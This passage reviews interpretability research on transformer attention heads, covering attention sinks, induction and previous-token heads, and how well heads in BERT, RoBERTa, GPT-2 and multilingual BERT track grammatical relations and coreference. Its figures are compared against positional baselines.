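Gradients describe only small changes, so a more direct test is to give attention heads another way to contribute nothing. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, trained BERT-base from scratch with a modified softmax. In one version, they multiplied each attention weight by 1.03, subtracted 0.03 and replaced negative results with zero. This turns any weight below about 0.029 into zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008, so all its weights become zero and it contributes nothing.

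The modified model predicted hidden words slightly better than the ordinary one, with a perplexity of 4.41 against 4.49 (lower perplexity means less uncertainty about the text). Its largest internal activation fell from about 735 to 20. Bondarenko and colleagues had traced such extreme values to attention heads that put nearly all their weight on separators, periods and commas, where the value vectors are small. An ordinary softmax needs extreme scores to push all the other weights close to zero. The extreme activations largely disappeared once attention weights could be exactly zero, as the no-op hypothesis would predict.

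The hypothesis also helps explain the low unlabelled attachment score (UAS) of specialised attention heads. The test ignores separators, so when an idle head attends mostly to them, its prediction depends on the small weights left on other tokens.

### Attention sinks in decoder-only models

In decoder-only models, the first token of the text usually receives the most attention. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after trying to make models process endless text while storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens stored, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book, so its predictions were useless. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only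 to 5.60, so the model needed tokens in the first positions, but it mattered little which ones.

Their explanation, like Clark and colleagues', starts from softmax. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so surplus weight has to go to some token. The first token is a convenient choice because every later token can attend to it.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted an attention head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. They tested ordinary text, random tokens and a single token repeated throughout:

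| Model | Ordinary text (%) | Random tokens (%) | One repeated token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Attention sinks still form when the input is random tokens, which have no grammar. They vanish in three of the models when all tokens are the same, because these models then compute the same vector at every position. GPT2-XL is an exception because it adds position information to each token's vector, which keeps the first token distinguishable.

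Gu and colleagues also trained small models, in which sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. In one variant, each attention head had an extra key whose value vector was fixed at zero, so that attending to it added nothing. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, while 73% had one on the extra key. The model's prediction error stayed practically the same. In another variant, the attention weights did not have to add up to 1. In a model with a billion parameters, this reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the error slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

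These experiments suggest that softmax is at least partly responsible for sinks, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that it makes them unavoidable in one artificial task. The model must output zero at every position except a special trigger token, where it must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker. If a one-layer model gave ordinary tokens noticeable weight at a position where the output should be zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero. But the model needs the same vectors to compute the average at the trigger, which it couldn't do if they were near zero. The weight therefore has to go to the start marker. For models with several layers, the paper proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position. Attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1 can solve the task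 without a sink.

Real attention heads can work in a similar way. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. They argue that this idling also helps the whole network by limiting how much information the layers mix between tokens, since too much mixing would make the vectors of different words hard to tell apart. Larger models should therefore need more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of attention heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the start marker rises from 46% in the 8B model to 78% in the 405B model.

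Barbero and colleagues tested the idea by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the start marker. But a model always trained with a start marker may simply malfunction without one, which weakens this evidence. In small models they trained that way, removing the marker raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

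Sinks seem to form differently in different models. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that the sink in Llama-2-7B appears around layer 2, where the size of the first token's vector also jumps. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the parts of GPT-2 that produce its sink, but notes that other models lacking one or another of these parts also have sinks.

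An attention head that puts a large weight on one token may still affect the others. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. Some add almost nothing to the other tokens, while others pass the same substantial vector to all of them, and the attention weights look alike. The second kind resembles the summary that Clark and colleagues ruled out for BERT's separators. In a decoder-only model, the first token cannot summarise the text either, because it cannot draw on anything that comes later, but a sink further along, such as one on a period, could summarise the text before it.

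Some newer designs give each attention head a gate that can shut off its output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this as removing the reason to have an attention sink. Fesser and colleagues found that gates in their image models eliminated idle sinks but increased the number of sinks that pass on shared information.

### How many attention heads could be grammatical?

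Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, estimated how common the various patterns are. They used versions of BERT-base that had received further training on specific tasks, such as recognising paraphrases. After labelling about 400 tables of attention weights by hand, they trained an image classifier to sort the rest into five types:

| Pattern | Where the weight goes |
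|---|---|
| Vertical | Mainly the start marker and separators |
| Diagonal | The previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of these two |
| Block | Tokens in the same sentence, when the input has two |
| Heterogeneous | Varies with the input, with no fixed shape |

Only the heterogeneous type seemed likely to reflect linguistic structure beyond adjacency. Its share ranged from 32% to 61% depending on the task. Kovaleva and colleagues present this as an upper bound, since a pattern with no obvious shape need not be grammatical. The figures are also rough because the classifier made mistakes (its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 0.86).

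Sorting heads by attention pattern can also obscure grammatical links. Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link verbs with subjects or nouns with pronouns, and all the candidates had diagonal patterns, meaning they attended to neighbouring words. English often puts these related words side by side, so the researchers could not tell whether the heads were following grammar or position.

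Kovaleva and colleagues studied links between a verb and its semantic roles, such as the buyer or the goods in a sale, and excluded pairs less than two tokens apart. Two of BERT's 144 attention heads gave these links unusually high weights. Disabling either one did not lower BERT's accuracy on any of the tasks they tested.

"Disabling" an attention head here means making it give every token the same weight, so it still passes on an average of the input. Disabling a single head sometimes lowered accuracy, but in every task, disabling certain heads raised it. The largest gains ranged from 0.1% to 1.2%. Disabling the entire first layer improved accuracy by 3.2% on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows logically from another.

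The largest gains are probably inflated, since they are the best of 144 results on the validation data. This selection can't explain why disabling a random attention head helped on average in two of the tasks, but those tasks had the smallest datasets, where scores fluctuate most. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that BERT has more heads than it needs. For two tasks that compare sentences, they found that a pair of important heads linked words that occurred in both sentences, which is useful for the comparison but is not a grammatical relation.

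### What previous-token attention heads are for

Attention to the previous token has a well-understood use in decoder-only models. It supplies the first step of a mechanism called induction, which continues sequences that have occurred before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate its effects with the opening of *Harry Potter*. Treating each name as one token, suppose that a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again:

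1. In an early layer, a previous-token attention head attends from "Dursley" to "Mrs" and copies information about "Mrs" into the vector at "Dursley".
2. In a later layer, an induction attention head computes a query from the second "Mrs". It matches the key at "Dursley", because that key now reflects the word before "Dursley".
3. The induction attention head therefore attends to "Dursley" and makes it more probable as the next word.

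Without the first step, the key at "Dursley" would contain nothing about "Mrs", so the query would have nothing to match. The mechanism doesn't require grammar, so Olsson and colleagues can identify induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. Induction can also mislead a model. When the text first mentions "Mrs Potter" after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley", the model predicts "Potter" less well than it did before it developed induction.

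The explanation implies that induction needs at least two layers, and Olsson and colleagues indeed found no induction attention heads in one-layer models. They then changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key:

$$k'_j = \sigma(a)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(a)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the number *a* for each attention head, and the function σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did learn to predict later tokens much better than earlier ones, as deeper models do. Information about the previous token appears to have been the missing ingredient. (A previous-token attention head is not the only possible source. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 also uses a second method, which finds an earlier copy of the current word and moves one position forward.)

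Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found one attention head in each of three models (124 to 410 million parameters) that attends almost exclusively to the previous token. In the smallest model, which follows GPT-2's design, disabling any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy on repeated random pairs from 16.1% by 5 to 10 percentage points. Disabling any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most one point. The model may still need previous-token attention, because several other previous-token heads, including the nearly exclusive one, could supply the same information.

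Disabling previous-token attention heads as a group can have a large effect. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), Gemma-2 9B is shown a series of sums whose answers are all one too high, and it continues the pattern. When these heads are disabled, the model returns almost completely to ordinary addition. Attention to the previous token therefore contributes to more than literal copying.

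How much a model depends on induction is harder to establish, partly because many attention heads can perform it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on sequences with a repeated structure, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. But in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), disabling only the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit models get from repetition, with the smallest loss in GPT-2-large. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that induction heads matter most for predicting tokens late in a text, while learning a task from a few examples depends more on a different type of head.

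These experiments all used decoder-only models, so they don't show what BERT's positional attention heads do. The five heads that attend to the next token cannot have counterparts in decoder-only models, which always mask the next token.

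## Do the findings hold in other models and other languages?

Most of the relation accuracies reported so far come from BERT-base and English. English has a fairly fixed word order, so a rule based on position finds many governors. Researchers have since run versions of the test on larger and differently trained encoders, on decoder-only models, and on a version of BERT trained on 104 languages.

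### BERT-large and RoBERTa

Htut and colleagues compared BERT-large with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained longer on more text. They counted a link between two words as found if either word attended most to the other. The table gives the best attention head's score for each relation, in order of BERT's margin over the positional baseline, with the dependent in italics.

| Relation | Example | BERT-large (%) | RoBERTa (%) | Baseline (%) | BERT's margin (points) |
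|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case marker | *in* the market | 88.8 | 75.6 | 38.7 | 50.1 |
| Object | sold the *shares* | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 45.9 |
| Determiner | *the* shares | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 39.6 |
| Nominal modifier | the price of *oil* | 66.7 | 47.4 | 35.4 | 31.3 |
| Auxiliary | *will* fall | 81.0 | 75.7 | 55.5 | 25.5 |
| Coordinating conjunction | shares *and* bonds | 67.4 | 69.0 | 43.4 | 24.0 |
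| Clausal subject | *selling* shares is wise | 48.1 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 22.2 |
| Punctuation | any punctuation mark | 40.5 | 37.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Conjunct | shares and *bonds* | 48.9 | 44.6 | 27.8 | 21.1 |
| Subject | *profits* fell | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 20.3 |
| Clause marker | *because* profits fell | 72.1 | 63.1 | 53.7 | 18.4 |
| Adverbial clause | sold because profits *fell* | 26.6 | 23.2 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
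| Oblique modifier | fell in *March* | 32.1 | 26.2 | 24.0 | 8.1 |
| Adjectival modifier | *new* shares | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 5.3 |
| Adverbial modifier | *recently* sold | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 5.0 |

The large margins for objects, determiners and prepositions and the small margin for adjectives agree with the results of Clark and colleagues for the smaller BERT. Oblique modifiers, which link a verb directly to the noun after the preposition, are much harder to find, and BERT's best attention head finds fewer than a third of them.

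RoBERTa scores lower than BERT on every relation except coordinating conjunctions, with a gap of 22 points for determiners. Scores can also differ a lot between versions of the same model. The BERT-large in the table converts all text to lower case, and a version that keeps capital letters scores 77.4% on objects, nine points lower. RoBERTa scores lower than that version on all fifteen relations. It beats the positional baseline on all fifteen, but by less than one point for adjectives and adverbs.

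RoBERTa does better than BERT on a wide range of language tasks, so its lower scores are poor evidence that it encodes less grammatical information. For example, it could divide a relation among more attention heads, and a test that reports only the best head would not detect this.

### Whole trees and the maximum spanning tree

The maximum spanning trees that Htut and colleagues built barely beat a chain of neighbouring words, for RoBERTa as well as for BERT. They built the trees with the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, which starts from the given root and attaches every other word to the word with the strongest link to it. If some words then form a loop, the algorithm breaks the loop where doing so loses the least weight.

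In an example with invented attention weights, the phrase is "chased the cat" and its root is "chased". "Cat" receives 0.8 from "the" and 0.6 from "chased", while "the" receives 0.5 from "cat" and 0.1 from "chased". Attaching each word to the one that attends to it most would join "the" and "cat" in a loop, cut off from the verb. Attaching "cat" to "chased" instead lowers the total weight by 0.2, while attaching "the" to "chased" lowers it by 0.4. The algorithm therefore attaches "cat" to "chased" and leaves "the" attached to "cat", which is the correct tree.

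For single relations, the tree method changed the ranking of the models. Htut and colleagues show results for subjects, objects, adverbs and adjectives, and RoBERTa now came out ahead of every version of BERT. They call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation is that RoBERTa often gives the right word a large weight that isn't the largest, which the tree method can use and the most-attended-word test can't. In the example, the tree includes the link between "chased" and "cat" even though "cat" receives more weight from "the".

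### Further training on other tasks

Further training on a specific task changed most scores only slightly. Htut and colleagues tested two such BERT-large models, one trained to classify English sentences as acceptable or unacceptable and the other to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The first model's scores stayed within about three points of the original's on most relations but rose by almost four on clausal subjects. The second model's scores fell by a few points on many relations but rose from 26.6% to 34.5% on adverbial clauses and from 48.1% to 63.0% on clausal subjects.

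The gain on clausal subjects, from 48.1% to 63.0%, probably rests on very few sentences. All seven percentages the paper gives for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the treebank contains only 27 clausal subjects. If so, the gain would be four more correct links.

### The same attention heads under different numbers

Later papers on the English BERT-base often report attention heads that are probably the same as ones found earlier, but numbered differently. Clark and colleagues report head 10 in layer 8 as the best attention head for objects and head 10 in layer 4 as the best for adjectives. Limisiewicz and colleagues name head 9 in layer 7 for objects and head 9 in layer 3 for adjectives. Their layer and head numbers are all one lower, as one would expect if the first paper counts from 1 and the second from 0. McGee and colleagues' numbers differ in the same way.

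These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Limisiewicz and colleagues show two attention heads for each of these two relations. If their labels were unrelated to the earlier ones, the chance of a match would be about 2 in 144 for each relation, or roughly 1 in 5,000 for both.

The published code doesn't settle whether 8-10 and 7-9 are the same attention head. According to its description, Clark and colleagues' program, *attention analysis*, stores the weights in Python arrays ordered by layer and attention head. Python counts array positions from 0, but the description doesn't specify whether the paper adds 1 to them. The match is therefore an inference. If it is right, several groups have found the same attention head, not separate examples of specialisation.

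### GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They did not measure relation accuracy. For each attention head, they calculated how much of its total weight connects words that are also linked in the dependency tree:

$$\text{dependency alignment} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, \mathrm{dep}(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}}$$

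Here dep(*i*, *j*) is 1 if an automatic parser links tokens *i* and *j* and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The researchers excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of all attention on average and over 97% in some heads.

The attention head with the highest alignment, 0.42, attends to the previous token almost regardless of the sentence's grammar. Adjacent tokens in these texts have a 42% chance of being grammatically linked, so a head that always picks the previous token scores 0.42. The chance falls to 7% at a distance of five tokens and 2% at ten. Alignment therefore mostly reflects the distance over which a head attends. Across the 144 attention heads, the correlation between average distance and alignment was −0.73, and the layers with the highest alignment (2 to 4, counting from 0) also had the shortest distances.

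This makes it hard to conclude much from the finding that alignment peaks in the lower and middle layers. The types of word that receive attention are more informative. Determiners, auxiliaries and negations receive more attention in the lower layers, and subjects receive more in the deeper ones.

Vig and Belinkov also looked up the sentences in which each attention head placed its largest single weights. One attention head in the last layer links the end of a long noun phrase to its main noun. In "the prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany", "Germany" attends to "prospects". No dependency relation joins these two words, but the link helps predict the next word, which is likely to be a verb with "prospects" as its subject. Another attention head in the same layer links a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", where the model has to predict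 the state. BERT also uses the words that follow a gap, so such patterns may be less useful to it. However, these examples are the most extreme for each attention head, and most attention heads responded to several kinds of pattern.

### Newer decoder-only models

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used a test closer to the original. They tested small GPT-2 models of their own and three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. For each word, they picked the word with the strongest connection to it in either direction.

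This comparison mixes weights of very different sizes. The tenth token divides its attention among ten tokens, giving each an average of 0.1. Later tokens divide theirs among more tokens, and in a text of 1,024 tokens they give the tenth only about 0.002 on average. Aoyama and Wilcox tried correcting for this and got similar results. But they report one average over all relations, weighted toward the common ones, so we can't tell from their results whether a decoder-only model has an attention head for objects as accurate as BERT's.

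Sashida and colleagues give scores for single relations in newer models. When they excluded links between neighbouring words, the best attention head for case markers was right for 68.0% of the remaining links in Llama 3 8B and 46.5% in Qwen3-8B. Heads in some recent text generators therefore also specialise in relations between non-adjacent words, but Sashida and colleagues give no positional baseline for these longer distances.

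Other evidence suggests that the same relations are easy to recover in different models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* compared BERT-base with two newer encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT, and with GPT-2 and GPT-J. In all five, clauses that depend on a preposition, as in "by *selling* shares", were the easiest relation to recover, and clausal subjects were the hardest. Subjects and objects had similar scores. These scores come from a trained probe, so they reflect what the models' vectors contain rather than what any attention head does.

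### Nine languages in one model

Limisiewicz and colleagues also applied their method to multilingual BERT, a single model that Google trained on Wikipedia in many languages. They used up to four attention heads per relation. The table gives each language's most common order of subject (S), verb (V) and object (O), and the average accuracy over relations that do not involve whole clauses.

| Language | Word order | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Margin (points) |
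|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | none dominant | 72.9 | 42.3 | 30.6 |
| Czech | SVO | 69.7 | 44.3 | 25.4 |
| French | SVO | 72.8 | 50.6 | 22.2 |
| Finnish | SVO | 77.0 | 55.6 | 21.4 |
| English | SVO | 73.2 | 52.8 | 20.4 |
| Indonesian | SVO | 64.2 | 47.0 | 17.2 |
| Japanese | SOV | 69.5 | 56.9 | 12.6 |
| Turkish | SOV | 68.0 | 60.0 | 8.0 |
| Korean | SOV | 32.4 | 41.8 | −9.4 |

The findings also hold in languages other than English. The margin over the baseline is slightly larger in Finnish and Czech than in English, even though those two languages express much of their grammar through word endings and have freer word order. The subject-verb-object languages average 71.4%, against a baseline of 50.1%.

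The SOV languages average 56.7% against 52.8%, but Korean accounts for much of the shortfall. Japanese and Turkish alone average about 68.8% against 58.5%, a margin of ten points, which is still only half the margin for SVO languages. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen less text in SOV languages during training. They did not test this, and three languages are too few to separate the effect of word order from the effects of the languages' other features.

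The Korean result may reflect differences between treebanks more than the model itself. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the Korean attention heads on one treebank and scored them on another, and Korean treebanks do not all follow the same annotation conventions. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, left Korean out of one of their comparisons because two of its treebanks differed in annotation. When they both chose and scored attention heads on the Korean treebank that Limisiewicz and colleagues had used for scoring, the best head did beat its baseline, recovering 64% of the links in the trees, against 55% for linking neighbouring words.

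### Eighteen languages and one subject attention head

Ravishankar and colleagues examined multilingual BERT in 18 languages, using treebanks that contain translations of the same 1,000 sentences, so differences in subject matter can't explain differences between the languages. For each attention head and each pair of words, they multiplied the attention weight in one direction by the weight in the other. The product is large only if the two words attend to each other. They computed maximum spanning trees from these products and scored them by UUAS, which ignores direction.

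The best attention head beat the chain of neighbouring words in all 18 languages, by six points on average. The margin was 13 points in Czech and German, 11 in English, and one in French, Italian and Chinese. A one-point margin means little, because choosing the best of 144 heads on perhaps 20,000 links could add almost that much by chance.

The languages with the highest scores are not always those where attention improves most on the baseline. Arabic, Korean and Turkish all score above 50%, but their baselines are also above or close to 50%. Ravishankar and colleagues point out that such languages often use word endings where English uses prepositions and other small words. UD links content words directly, so without small words between them, the linked words stand next to each other and are easy to find. For Chinese and Japanese, they suspect that the tokenizer affects the results. It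 separates Chinese characters from one another, so some attention may go to putting words back together. They found no explanation for French and Italian.

Their results for single relations are stronger. Averaged over the languages, the best attention heads found 88% of determiners, 85% of adjectival modifiers, 64% of objects and 58% of subjects. Subjects have the lowest score of the four, but they provide the best evidence that attention heads follow more than position. In Hindi the verb comes last, and the object and its modifiers often stand between it and the subject. The best fixed offset finds only 10% of Hindi subjects, compared with 39% in English. The same attention head, 3-9, finds 52% in Hindi and 60% in English. A rule about distance that suited English would fail in Hindi, so this attention head must use something that the two languages have in common. (It has no connection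 with the adjective attention head 3-9 in the English BERT, which is a different model.)

Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that subjects tended to involve similar attention heads across their nine languages, except in Japanese, and that these heads rarely served other relations. For adjectives, French shared two attention heads with German and one with other languages, although most French adjectives follow the noun. The researchers suggest that a few very common adjectives that precede it, such as *bon* and *petit*, may be responsible. If so, the overlap would be weaker evidence for a shared grammatical function than the subject attention head in Hindi. The best attention head for objects was less consistent, varying widely between languages in the 18-language study.

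### Training attention heads to show trees

The weak results for whole trees could mean that attention weights can't represent a full tree, or that predicting words doesn't require one. To test this, Ravishankar and colleagues trained multilingual BERT further, together with a parser, on the annotated sentences of all 18 languages.

After this training, the best single attention head recovered 71% of the links in English, up from 47%, and 78% in Czech, up from 53%. Scores did not improve in Turkish or Korean, and they fell slightly in Japanese and Chinese. The gains show that attention heads can represent much more of a tree than ordinary training leads them to, but the researchers appear to have scored the heads on the sentences they had used for training, so some of the gain may be memorisation.

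The researchers then repeated the training while allowing only some of the model's matrices to change. Changing only the matrices that produce the value vectors raised the English score to 64%, about as much as changing the query and key matrices together (65%). This is surprising because attention weights are computed from queries and keys. But the value vectors of one layer feed into the next, so changing them can change the queries and keys in later layers even when those layers' own query and key matrices stay the same.

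Training BERT-large to judge acceptability or logical consequence had left its attention heads almost unchanged. Those tasks require only one answer per sentence or pair of sentences, whereas a parser must identify the governor of every word, so training a parser puts much more direct pressure on attention to change.

### How much of the evidence is about English and BERT

Scholars sometimes describe specialised attention heads as established in language models generally. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, writes that research has "amply shown" them in large language models and translation models. Four of the five studies cited for this claim are from 2018 or 2019, and they examined translation models, BERT and RoBERTa.

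The wider literature on grammar in language models has a similar bias. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025, including many that do not concern attention heads. Of these articles, 91% tested English and 69% tested no other language. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the more than 3,000 results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Most articles studied either encoders or decoder-only models, and only 13% compared the two.

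Research focuses on English, which probably makes models look better than they are in other languages. Graichen and colleagues grouped languages into levels by how much digital text and how many tools exist for them. Across 113 languages, models' accuracy rose by about seven percentage points with each higher level. This fits the suggestion that multilingual BERT does worse on languages it has seen less of, but the tests measured the models' output, not how their attention heads behave.

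Of the 140 articles in the review that looked at models' internal workings, 79% reported clear evidence of grammatical knowledge. Graichen and colleagues warn that journals and conferences tend to favour positive findings. They tried to combine the results by method and grammatical phenomenon, but the groups were too small and varied to compare.

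## Do attention heads follow chains of reference?

Dependency relations hold within a sentence, but a text often mentions the same person or thing in several sentences. Clark and colleagues therefore also tested whether BERT's attention heads link coreferring expressions, which are expressions that refer to the same person or thing. They used documents from CoNLL-2012, which are annotated for coreference, and cut each one to 128 tokens to save memory.

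The annotation marks whole expressions, called mentions, such as "the new director", but the test uses single words. The researchers therefore reduced each mention to its main word, here "director", and measured how often that word attends most to the main word of one of the mention's antecedents. If "Anna" and "the new director" both come before "she" and name the same woman, either "Anna" or "director" counts as a correct target for "she".

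They compared the attention heads with two one-line rules and a slightly larger rule-based system. The system looks for a mention with identical wording, then one with the same main word, then one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally any mention. It stops at the first rule that finds a match and takes the nearest one.

| Method | All (%) | Pronouns (%) | Names (%) | Common nouns (%) |
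|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Attention head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

Clark and colleagues also list 83% for a trained neural system, but only as a rough guide. That figure covers a different set of links, because the system worked on whole documents, where a mention can have many more candidates before it, and found mentions by a different method.

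The attention head also has a harder task than the rules, which makes its 65% more impressive. The rules choose among mentions, while the head has to pick the right word out of the whole text. It may be marked wrong for attending to a later mention of the same person, since only earlier ones count as antecedents.

### What attention head 5-4 might be detecting

An attention head could reach 65% by following repeated words, similar meanings, agreement in number and gender, or reference itself.

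Repeated words can't be the whole explanation. An attention head that only linked repetitions should score about as well as the same-word rule, and on names 5-4 is only six points better. But it is 17 points better on pronouns and 18 on common nouns. (The rule gets as many as 47% of pronouns right because texts often repeat them, as in "she said she would".)

For common nouns, Clark and colleagues suggest that the attention head may match synonyms as well as identical words. It could then link "the firm" to "the company", which the same-word rule misses. This is plausible, but they don't compare the head with a rule that picks the noun closest in meaning, so we can't confirm it from the table. Matching by meaning also does little to explain the pronoun results, because "she" has hardly any meaning of its own.

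Agreement may better explain how attention head 5-4 handles pronouns. The rule-based system adds to the same-word rule a check for identical wording, a check for agreement and a fallback for when the other checks fail. It scores 70% on pronouns, compared with 47% for the same-word rule and 64% for head 5-4. The head's success with pronouns therefore doesn't require anything beyond repetition, agreement and nearness.

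If head 5-4 followed reference itself, it should still succeed where these cues mislead, such as when a text mentions two men before "he" or uses "the company" for two different companies. The published accuracies mix such cases with easy ones. Head 5-4 scores below the rules in every column, so the table provides no evidence that the head does anything the rules can't.

*A Primer in BERTology* draws a stronger conclusion from the same numbers. It describes attention head 5-4 as on a par with a rule-based system and says this would seem to require a lot of syntactic knowledge. But the rule-based system needs very little syntax, just enough to find the main word of each mention, so matching it is weak evidence of syntactic knowledge. The survey also cites an experiment in which replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85% of BERT's predictions. A model that followed reference alone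 would give the same answers whatever the names were, though the experiment tested BERT's output and not head 5-4 itself.

Documents of 128 tokens also leave out most long-distance links. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Pandit and Hou, who found attention heads in BERT's higher layers that link an expression to the earlier one needed to interpret it. These links were weaker when the two expressions were six to ten sentences apart, and most 128-token texts are shorter than that.

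### Pronouns in a translation model

Finding antecedents directly helps a model with some tasks, such as translating "it" into Russian. Russian has three grammatical genders, so the translation depends on the noun that "it" stands for, which may be in the previous sentence. In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer on two million pairs of English and Russian film subtitles and gave it the previous English sentence as context. They designed the model so that context could enter only through a single attention layer, which makes that layer's attention weights easier to interpret than BERT's.

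Most of the attention to the context went to the markers at its start and end. The researchers suspect that attending to these markers lets the model take nothing from the context, much as BERT's attention heads may use separators. Of all English words, "it" gave the most attention to the context's real words, 0.376 on average.

They then checked whether the most-attended word belonged to the pronoun's antecedent, using only contexts with more than one noun. For "it", attention agreed with an automatic coreference system in 58% of cases, while always choosing the last noun agreed in 52%. For "you" and "I", always choosing the first noun worked better than choosing the last, agreeing in 63% and 56% of cases, while attention agreed in 67% and 62%.

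Automatic systems make mistakes, so the researchers also had people mark the antecedents of "it" in 500 examples. Where the annotators found a noun antecedent in the context, attention was right 72% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the last noun and 77% for the automatic system. The 18-point gap between attention and the last-noun rule is good evidence that attention depends on more than position. It is weaker evidence of coreference, because the researchers didn't test a rule based on agreement. "It" seldom refers to a person, for example, so choosing the last noun that isn't a person might close part of the gap.

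The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation. When "it" referred to a noun in the context, adding the context raised the score by 4.8 points where the Russian pronoun was feminine and by only 0.3 where it was masculine. This difference is expected, since a model without context tends to guess masculine anyway.

Voita and colleagues averaged the weights over all the attention heads in the layer, so their result does not show whether any single head specialised in pronouns.

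### Repeated names in GPT-2

The best-understood case of attention heads keeping track of people involves repeated names rather than pronouns. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

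A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The researchers identified three main groups of attention heads that carry it out:

| Attention heads | Active at | Attend mostly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | the second "John" | the first "John" | record that the name is a repeat, and where it occurred before |
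| S-inhibition (S for subject) | "to" | the second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | "to" | "Mary" | make "Mary" more probable as the next word |

Two induction heads do the same job as the duplicate-token heads in a different way. The full explanation includes 26 attention heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the other attention heads, the model kept 87% of its preference for the correct name.

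To find these attention heads, the researchers ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's contribution to a later component with the one it made on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that connection mattered. To test what the name movers do with the words they attend to, the researchers simulated full attention to a name. That name was among the five most favoured next words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average attention head.

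The duplicate-token attention heads respond to repetition, which is different from coreference. A pronoun can refer to the same person as a name without repeating it, and a story about two men called John uses the same name for different people. When Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of random tokens, which refer to nothing, these heads still attended strongly from a token to its earlier occurrence.

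These heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, rather than which name it was. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with output from sentences where the repeated name first occurred in a different place, the model's preference fell by nearly as much as when they interfered with the S-inhibition attention heads. Output from sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect.

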